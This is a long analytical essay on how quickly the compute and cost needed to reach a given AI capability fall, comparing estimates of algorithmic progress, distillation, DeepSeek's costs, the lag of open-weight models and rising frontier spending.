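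Leaving out post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. Scher counted the benefits of post-training but mostly left out its compute, on the grounds that it was less than 10% of pre-training compute for nearly all the models in the data, with Grok 4 an exception. As developers use more compute for post-training, this omission will make new models appear to need less compute than they do. Estimates that cover only pre-training, by contrast, miss the reductions in compute that post-training makes possible. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute.

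Inference compute is harder to set aside. Scher argued that a model's running costs are usually small in absolute terms, citing a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That is a reasonable argument about whether a criminal could afford to use a dangerous model. It is less convincing for transformative AI, which under Karnofsky's detailed definition might have to do most jobs at about the cost of a human worker. A project could miss that target if it saved on training by building a model that was very expensive to run.

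### Typical models and the most efficient ones

A different problem with the fitted equations is that most assume all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If good methods let a laboratory use less data, the equation overestimates progress. In one set of simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

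Whitfill also found a hint that the 2024 estimate was too fast. When researchers keep the methods fixed and vary only the amount of training text, the exponent that describes how quickly errors shrink is about 0.37. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, it was about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the estimated progress about nine times slower. Applied to the whole estimate, that would reduce the improvement from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year.

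Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues had already attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data. A rate of 12% also seems far too slow next to direct comparisons that don't use the exponent, such as the one between the two Qwen models. But the objection still weakens the case for any exact figure from the 2024 study.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated separate effects for compute, release period and developer, rather than assuming that all laboratories were equal. They used data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3-fold a year. On a mathematics test, the reduction was 11-fold.

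Some falls in the same data were much faster. The least compute any major developer needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. If each fall took about two years, the yearly rates were roughly 7-fold and 90-fold. Estimates from this one dataset can therefore range from 3-fold to 90-fold a year, depending on whether the analyst follows the shared trend or the most efficient model.

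Models differ greatly in efficiency, even when they come from the same company, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two approaches. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the range used compute 41 times more efficiently than models near the bottom. With such a wide range, the least compute used to reach a given capability would tend to fall as developers released more models, even if the typical model got no better. Some record-setting models may also be unusually good at the particular test, or may have needed less compute of their own because they learned from a stronger model.

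The shared trend is the safer guide for a project that plans to wait. The faster rate applies only if the project can match the world's most efficient developer on the kind of task that developer's model did well on.

### A best guess for 2026

Ho's best guess of a 10-fold fall per year, with an interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, comes from a February 2026 review of these estimates. The figure covers all training compute, including post-training. It is a judgment rather than the output of a formula, and Ho acknowledged that it might have been different on another day.

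The main evidence for a fast rate is that several ways of estimating it, with different weaknesses, all give a fall of several-fold a year. Ho added a direct comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Based on how scores on that test rise with compute, the comparison suggests that AI methods improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year. That is slower than Ho's central guess, though well within the interval around it.

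Combining the older figure of 3-fold a year for pre-training with gains from post-training also gives roughly 10-fold. Anthropic once estimated informally, without explanation, that post-training improves about 3-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives 9-fold. Ho didn't derive the guess this way and put little weight on Anthropic's number, but the calculation shows that a 10-fold rate doesn't require pre-training progress to have sped up.

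Forecasters already use rates of this size. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6-fold estimate and multiplies the gains from algorithms, hardware and spending to get growth of about 10-fold a year, which it calls conservative.

| Estimate | Data | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
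| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores, 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Scher | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 between scores |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | About 3-fold (shared trend) | None given by year |
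| Ho's best guess | Review of earlier estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Some are 95% intervals, Ho's is an 80% interval, and Scher's is the spread between lines.

Research since February has not narrowed the range much. In late November, Epoch AI's running list of its work, *AI software progress*, showed no newer estimate of the rate. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Because Tadepalli was studying how efficiently trained models run, this rate is based mainly on the fall in inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test. It is therefore weak evidence against a faster fall in training compute. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and found that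 this rate was the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could speed itself up without more computing power.

Better data alone may not be enough to determine how fast the compute requirement falls, because the fitted equations generally assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares them to the way economists attribute to technology any growth that labor and capital don't explain. If some methods save more compute in larger training runs, part of the apparently steady progress comes from developers using more compute, and the measured rate would not apply to a project of a different size.

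A rate that fits one or two years may also be too fast for a longer wait. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold a year, it would have fallen about a million-fold in that time. Ho finds it hard to explain such a large fall by better algorithms alone, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data and from methods that work best at large scale.

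## What produces the savings, and who can use them

Much of the fall in training compute comes from better training text and from a few design changes that help mainly in very large training runs. Some models also became cheap to train by learning from stronger ones. Published methods, which anyone who waits can look up, don't seem to explain most of the savings on their own. How much a late project can save depends on its size, its data and which existing models it can use.

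### Methods that save more in larger runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They started with ablation experiments, in which a researcher swaps one part of a modern model for its older equivalent and measures how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well as before. Their test model was small, with 3.6 million weights, and used the transformer design, as nearly all current language models do.

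No single part mattered much. Going back to an older way of encoding word order raised the compute needed 1.44-fold, and going back to an older arrangement of the steps that keep the network's numbers in a stable range raised it 1.87-fold. The gains also overlapped. Reverting four changes at once raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, though their separate effects multiply to about 3.4-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Even after adding estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

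Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the training run. Before transformers, the LSTM (long short-term memory) was a leading design for language. It reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP the multiple was 26. A revised version of the paper raises the 6.3 to 7.9, but the transformer's advantage still grows with the size of the training run.

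The pattern follows from how fast each design improves. In the revised experiments, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove shrank in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. If a transformer with compute C does as well as an LSTM with *f* times as much, then

*A* × C^(−0.093) = *B* × (*f* × C)^(−0.067)

where *A* and *B* are constants. Solving for *f* gives a factor that grows in proportion to C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. This is a scale-dependent improvement, a change of method that saves a larger factor the more compute a project uses.

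Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose savings depend strongly on scale, a new way of dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. Developers had followed advice from 2020 to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used their Chinchilla model to show that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally. By the formula in the paper, this correction saves very little compute at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed about 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

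The total gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the paper's estimate of the frontier in 2025. The switch to transformers contributes 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10-fold, leaving a factor of only about 2.5 for everything else. The two changes make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

A project with little compute would have gained far less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates from the paper's first version that a project held at 10^18 FLOP would have gained 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, instead of 21,400-fold. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. If the project had already used transformers in 2017, the paper's other improvements would have given it a gain of roughly 3-fold over the eight years.

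Even a large project can misread the measured rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all built in the same way. Their efficiency seems to grow about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with slightly simpler transformers, because the method hasn't changed. A developer deciding whether to wait would build a transformer today, so progress relative to LSTMs is a poor guide to what waiting would save.

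Scale-dependence can also favor waiting. If researchers discovered another change like the transformer during the wait, it would save more on a run of 10^28 FLOP than on any run so far. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, may already be such a change. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a fixed 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successes at tasks, may also need scale, because a model that almost never succeeds gives the training little to reward. But the latecomer still has to pay for a large run to get these savings.

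### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the headline total extrapolates over more than five orders of magnitude. In the revised version, the total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total becomes 485-fold or almost 36,000-fold, even if the curve still matches the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The researchers also found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

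Ho gives the result considerable weight but points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependence can't easily explain that improvement, but better data might.

The NanoGPT speedrun is also evidence that small-model training can improve quickly. In this public contest, programmers compete to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of prediction error in the least time. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold gain, or between 6- and 7-fold a year. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, nearly all of it came from needing fewer FLOP rather than from running the same calculations faster.

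This seems to conflict with a 3-fold gain in eight years, but the contest is unusual. Contributors could tune everything to one small model and one target, and METR warns that training at this size probably looks very different from training models with 100 billion weights or more. The contest is good evidence that a small project can save a lot when many people work on its exact problem and publish the results, but weaker evidence about what a project can save on a problem that others aren't working on.

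### What improved, apart from scale

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) sorts the improvements since 2018 by what they changed. Byrnes, who admits having no experience training language models, estimates that changes to the learning method itself, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced savings of less than 10-fold over that period, or about 30% a year. Other inventions let models handle long texts without running out of memory. Byrnes thinks these are probably very important but can't quantify them.

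Optimizations make the same training setup run faster on the same hardware. They can save a great deal when the first version of a program is crude, but the savings are limited because a chip can be busy at most 100% of the time. They also have to be redone whenever the hardware changes. A latecomer that uses different chips from everyone else, as a state under export controls might, would have to do much of this work itself.

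The fourth category is data, which includes text that experts are paid to write, better filtering of web pages, and text generated by other models. Byrnes separates out changes that gave models new abilities and are hard to express as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length. One reader objected that these changes save compute too, since a small model that reasons can match a larger one that doesn't. The objection seems right if the question is what a given capability costs, and Byrnes's figure for learning methods then leaves out some of the most valuable progress.

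Nanochat, a small open program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a concrete case for comparing the categories. It trains a model that does slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's 2019 training run used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours and cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison 2026). Nanochat's run took about three hours on one server with eight H100s and cost about $73. That is about 600 times cheaper after seven years, or about 2.5 times cheaper each year.

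Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold of this, better learning methods for 5-fold, optimizations for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold, which multiply to 600. These are guesses at how the total could arise, and Byrnes didn't check them in detail. Without hardware, the factors multiply to 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is much slower than most recent estimates of algorithmic progress, which is expected if small runs benefit less. All the savings reached the public, since anyone can download Karpathy's program and the text it trains on.

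GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from carefully selected educational pages. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested how much such differences in data matter by training combinations of seven public model designs and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a set of fairly easy tests, the newest design and data together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.6 a year over the same period.

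A small project may get more of this saving than a large one. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost everything and may gain more from extra text than from cleaner text. The collections in the experiment were also mostly drawn from the same archive of web pages, which developers can filter only so far. A latecomer can copy the filtering for free, but not the data a rival has bought from experts.

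### Amodei's 4-fold a year

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that progress in training efficiency had reached about 4-fold a year. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* attributes this progress to "compute multipliers", which every frontier company regularly finds and which are often worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. With a 2-fold multiplier, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million.

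Byrnes found the figure baffling, because 4-fold a year, compounded over the seven years developers had been training transformers on text, comes to about 16,000-fold, far more than the known changes in method seem able to explain. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains that belong to hardware. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys more chips, and the extra communication in the larger cluster lowers that to 40%. Its engineers then work the figure back up to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5-fold improvement. From outside, utilization hasn't changed and the company has more chips, so anyone who multiplies the 1.5 by the growth in chips counts part of the growth twice.

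Several readers replied that Amodei had given 4-fold as the current rate, not as the average since 2018. Their interpretation fits the text better than Byrnes's, because the essay says that an earlier estimate was 1.68-fold a year and that progress had probably sped up since. If the rate was 1.68-fold for four years and 4-fold for three, the total is about 500-fold, which is easier to believe. Byrnes still thinks Amodei must have meant at least 3,000-fold, because three of the rare 10-fold multipliers alone would make 1,000-fold.

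Anyone who budgets with the 4-fold figure still risks counting hardware gains twice. Amodei notes that the 1.68-fold estimate left out hardware and other efficiency gains, then gives 4-fold without saying whether it includes them. If it does, multiplying it by a 30% to 49% yearly gain in price-performance counts hardware twice. Methods and data would then account for closer to 3-fold a year.

### Learning from a stronger model

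Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can learn to reproduce the teacher's answers, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than the answer alone. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and that training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

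The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, and a developer who had to train both would have used 103. Using an existing teacher saves 97 units compared with training BERT, but a developer who wants a model better than any that exists has no teacher to use. Ho explains that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to match models trained with 10^25 FLOP but doesn't let another run of that size surpass them.

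Distillation could nevertheless keep making a fixed level of ability cheaper for years. One of Byrnes's readers argued that the gains should end once every small model has learned from a larger one, but Byrnes replied that the larger models, or teachers, keep getting better. A model with 40 billion weights and a stronger teacher might match one with 100 billion weights and a weaker teacher. His reply seems correct, but it also means that the saving continues only while somebody pays for better teachers.

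Distillation is one source of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. Developers also have models rephrase existing documents, so that a student trains on the same facts in several forms. Some synthetic data doesn't require a stronger model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won. Similarly, a language model can attempt mathematics problems or programming tasks with checkable answers, then train on its successful attempts. A pioneer can do this too, but it has to spend compute on failed attempts that a student avoids by training on its teacher's successes.

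A latecomer also needs access to the teacher. Anyone can run a downloaded model as often as they like and see everything it produces, but the developer of a closed model decides who may use it and what they see. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, showed users only its final answers, so rivals couldn't simply train on the reasoning that led to them.

### DeepSeek as a latecomer

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its model V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model based on it, R1, in January 2025. V3 came close to leading American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek put its training cost at about $6 million. Many people concluded that a newcomer had done for a few million dollars what had cost American companies billions.

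According to Amodei, the real comparison is much less dramatic. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, 9 to 12 months before his essay appeared in January 2025, and V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. With costs falling 4-fold a year, a model of Sonnet's quality should have become 3 to 4 times cheaper by the time of the essay. V3 was somewhat worse, which Amodei treats as equivalent to a further 2-fold difference in cost. On these figures, DeepSeek caught up at about the normal price, since a latecomer could expect to pay about 8 times less than Anthropic had, or roughly $4 million to $6 million if Sonnet cost $30 million to $50 million.

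Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend controls on chip exports to China, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But he also praises V3's engineering, which used less memory for long texts and pushed the mixture-of-experts design further than before.

The $6 million covers only the training run, not salaries, experiments or failed attempts. The press reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100. Amodei couldn't confirm this but put their cost at about $1 billion, more than 160 times the cost of the run, and thought that the major American laboratories had only two or three times as many. DeepSeek could also use the chips for other projects, so the whole $1 billion shouldn't be counted as V3's cost. Still, DeepSeek was a large project, even though it came late, so its success is poor evidence that a small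 project could do the same.

R1 shows more clearly how a latecomer can skip pre-training. Amodei thought R1 was probably very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and a million dollars still bought large gains. Other developers can also skip pre-training by starting from an openly released model. Amodei expected the reinforcement learning stage to get more expensive as companies scaled it up.

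Outsiders can't easily tell how much DeepSeek saved by distillation. Amodei took the company's account of its training at face value and took no position on reports that it had learned from Western models. Ho thinks a good deal of distillation would help explain how DeepSeek got close to o1 within months, but adds that Chinese companies have not caught up through distillation alone. If DeepSeek saved much this way, its costs would be a poor guide for a project that had no stronger model to learn from.

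### What leading laboratories keep to themselves

The leading American laboratories now publish little about how they train their models, but some of their Chinese competitors describe their methods in detail. The reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 explain how to route text through hundreds of experts, save memory and rephrase documents. One of Byrnes's readers attributes a 2-fold saving to a single published method, an optimizer called Muon. A latecomer can use all these methods without hiring anyone from the laboratories that invented them.

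Readers can copy a paper's methods more easily than its data. Byrnes also compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two models from 2023 that other groups trained on a public text collection. Despite two more years of published research, the later models needed about ten times as much compute as Gopher to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Byrnes found no method in Gopher's published description that obviously explained the difference, and suspects the data, because DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. No experiment has tested whether the data or the methods explain it.

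Mertens and colleagues tried to measure such advantages across companies. After adjusting for compute and release date, they estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. These figures include the effects of everything specific to a company, including the teacher models it used. Microsoft's large advantage may come partly from its Phi models, which are small and rely heavily on synthetic data. If so, it partly reflects access to teacher models.

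Company secrets seem to matter less for the most capable models. Between the first and last periods in the data, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 88% of the newer model's performance, up from 77% for the older one. This result rests mainly on one broad multiple-choice test. If it holds more generally, not knowing other companies' secrets can greatly hinder a latecomer trying to match a modest existing model, but a lack of chips will be the bigger obstacle for one trying to build the world's most capable model.

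Employees who change jobs carry some of this knowledge with them. Their knowledge of failed experiments may be especially useful, because companies rarely publish their failures and a newcomer would otherwise have to repeat them. Employees can't legally take a private data set, and a method designed for 100,000 chips is of limited use to an employer with 1,000. A leak or theft could include the data or the finished weights. Stolen weights would save the thief the whole cost of training that model, but the thief wouldn't learn from them how to build a better one.

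### How far behind open and Chinese models are

An open-weight model gives others more than a paper does, because anyone can download it, run it, train it further or use it to train other models. By mid-2026, open-weight models included Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion (Tunguz, 2026). At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a user would need at least 18 H100s just to hold it in memory. That is a small fraction of the hardware needed to train such a model.

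Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined capabilities index, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. The gap is wider on some specialized tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model at cyber tasks and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

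The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those with private questions.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined index, 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
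| AI Security Institute | Cyber abilities | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that open models do better on tests their developers could prepare for, so their real lag is probably longer than four months. But they are also useful outside tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

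Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so these figures are also a rough guide to how far China is behind. They could overstate the gap if a Chinese company has a better unreleased model, or understate it if American laboratories are holding back more.

Open developers tend to have fewer chips, which may explain part of their lag in capability. If older methods and data explained the whole lag, a developer four to seven months behind would need more compute than the leader to reach the same capability. It would need about two to four times as much if the compute required falls 10-fold a year, and less than twice as much if it falls 3-fold a year. A well-funded latecomer could afford either amount, as long as it could buy the chips.

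## Why being first gets dearer while catching up gets cheaper

Developers of open models stay within months of the leaders, but they have leaders to follow. Almost every saving described so far reduced the cost of something a model had already done. Nobody has built transformative AI, so anyone who waits for it to get cheaper is counting on savings that no one can yet measure. Meanwhile, setting a new record has been getting more expensive.

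### From a known capability to an unknown one

Some of the measured savings in reproducing old results should carry over to a first attempt at a new one. A better chip runs any program faster, and a training method that saves compute at every scale should also save it on a run larger than any so far. But the first developer has no stronger model to distill and can't be sure that the goal is attainable.

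Suppose the compute needed to match a score that models have already reached falls 16-fold a year, the median of Scher's catch-up estimates, but the compute needed for a capability that no model has reached falls only 3-fold a year. After three years, the first will have fallen about 4,100-fold and the second 27-fold. A planner who used the catch-up rate for the new capability would therefore set aside about 150 times too little compute.

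There also has to be some amount of compute that would be enough. Once a model has reached a score, we know that such an amount exists for that score. For transformative AI, there may be no affordable amount that would be enough with today's methods. In that case, small yearly savings would help little until somebody had a new idea.

### The falling price of a known score

The contrast between old and new capabilities is clearest in what users pay to run models. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The price fell 47% a quarter on average, which compounds to 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

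The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If it slows evenly, the price falls about 350-fold over those two years, compared with 5,600-fold if the initial rate had lasted.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a different method and got a slower rate. They took the lowest price on offer for each model from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used to complete a test. They then fitted the equation

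log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

where the score is on a scale that stretches out near 0% and 100%, because the last few points are the hardest to gain. The term β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
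|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| Software engineering | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models |

The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include a rise in price.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. The regression fits one slope to scores of all ages, so it averages the fast early decline with the slower decline that follows. When Gundlach and colleagues split the science results by score, the price fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models and only 1.7-fold for the worst. That fits Roodman and Bye's finding that newly reached scores get cheaper fastest. The studies also cover different periods, since Roodman and Bye's data run into 2026.

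Epoch AI published a much wider range in 2025, with the price per token falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. Newer reasoning models write far more tokens for each answer, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price of an answer.

The 75-fold fall in price in the first year starts only when someone reaches the score, so it is a weaker reason to wait than it might seem.

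### Prices and costs

A company may charge more or less for an answer than it costs to produce. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium when it is first to offer some level of performance, until competitors catch up. Some of the early fall in price would then come from a shrinking profit margin rather than cheaper production. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, raised the opposite problem. AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying part of the users' bill, and prices would then fall faster than costs.

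Open-weight models can partly show whether prices fell because profit margins shrank. Anyone with chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their price near the cost of running them. On the science test, their price fell almost as fast as the price of all models, so shrinking margins can explain little of the overall decline. On mathematics, it fell only 4.7-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold for all models, so competition may account for a factor of about 2.5, though the intervals for the two estimates overlap.

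Gundlach and colleagues then divided the open-weight figures by the gain from cheaper hardware and attributed the rest, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms and data. They treated Rahman's 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, which slightly overstates the gain (1.43-fold instead of 1.3-fold). Using 1.3-fold would raise the remainder to about 3.5-fold, but using Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 49% would bring it back to about 3-fold.

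Lehr's objection is harder to settle, but some companies' accounts are evidence against it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic earned $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion on the computing that served its customers. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also earned more than they spent on this kind of computing. All three lost money because of their spending on research, training and staff. So on average they charged more for answers than the computing cost them, though they may have charged less for some products. Investors were mostly paying to develop new models.

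Another reader pointed out that the price of a test answer leaves out much of what finished work costs, such as failed attempts, checking, and the time of the person who approves the result. This reader expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems likely wherever a person still has to check the work, and it matters for any definition of transformative AI that compares its cost with a human worker's.

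### The rising price of the best

In the same data that show 5- to 10-fold falls, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. If inference gets 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

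Someone with a fixed budget therefore sees slower progress than the record scores show. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science test improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. It also disappears on the science test when only the seven record-setting models are included, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from the effect of time.

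Training costs have risen too, even though chips have become cheaper. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now gives 3.5-fold a year for training costs and 5-fold for training compute. These figures are consistent because chips provide 49% more compute per dollar each year, so 5-fold more compute costs about 3.4 times as much.

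The cost of the most expensive single training run has grown more slowly, by about 2-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts this record in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. However, developers have become more secretive, and the chart includes only runs whose cost someone has been able to estimate.

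Spending by whole companies has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending has grown 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so part of the growth comes from having more customers.

Growth like this can't last long. Anthropic's spending is close to $40 billion a year, and two more years of 4-fold annual growth would bring it to $640 billion. The whole industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the largest laboratories already plan data centers and equipment costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, but concludes that financing is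 unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

The cost of building transformative AI could well be falling even as the leaders spend more every year to get closer to it. Setting a record costs more each year partly because each record is better than the last, and a leader that kept its budget fixed would probably still set new records, only more slowly. The rising costs are therefore for a target that keeps moving, whereas transformative AI is a fixed target. It differs from the fixed capabilities whose prices are falling in that nobody has reached it yet.

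### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how the same improvements can help both followers, through an access effect, and leaders, through a performance effect. Suppose one developer can spend $1 billion on a training run and another $10 million, and the cost of a given result falls 3.9-fold a year, the slower of the two rates in the earlier illustration. The access effect means that after 3.4 years the smaller developer can afford what the larger one can do today. The performance effect means that the larger developer's $1 billion then buys a run that would cost $100 billion today. Because of this second effect, Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

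In this example, the small developer stays 3.4 years behind as long as both budgets are fixed. But if the leader raises its spending 3.5-fold a year, after three years it uses about 4,300 times the small developer's computing power, instead of 100 times. With gains of 3.9-fold a year, the small developer would need more than six years to close that gap.

Real followers do much better. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier by Epoch AI's index, because their developers have growing budgets too and can learn from the leaders' methods and models. Access to finished models spreads even further. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. But the access effect, as Pilz and colleagues use the term, is about being able to train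 a model, which is very different from running one on a home computer.

A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) questions how much the leaders' extra spending will be worth. It argues that "meek" models trained on modest budgets should approach the performance of the best, because each additional dollar of compute improves a model less than the last. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee this. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, as many of the fitted equations assume, a 100-fold advantage in compute always adds the same number of points. The gap closes only if returns diminish faster than that, as they do on a test where the leader is already close to full marks.

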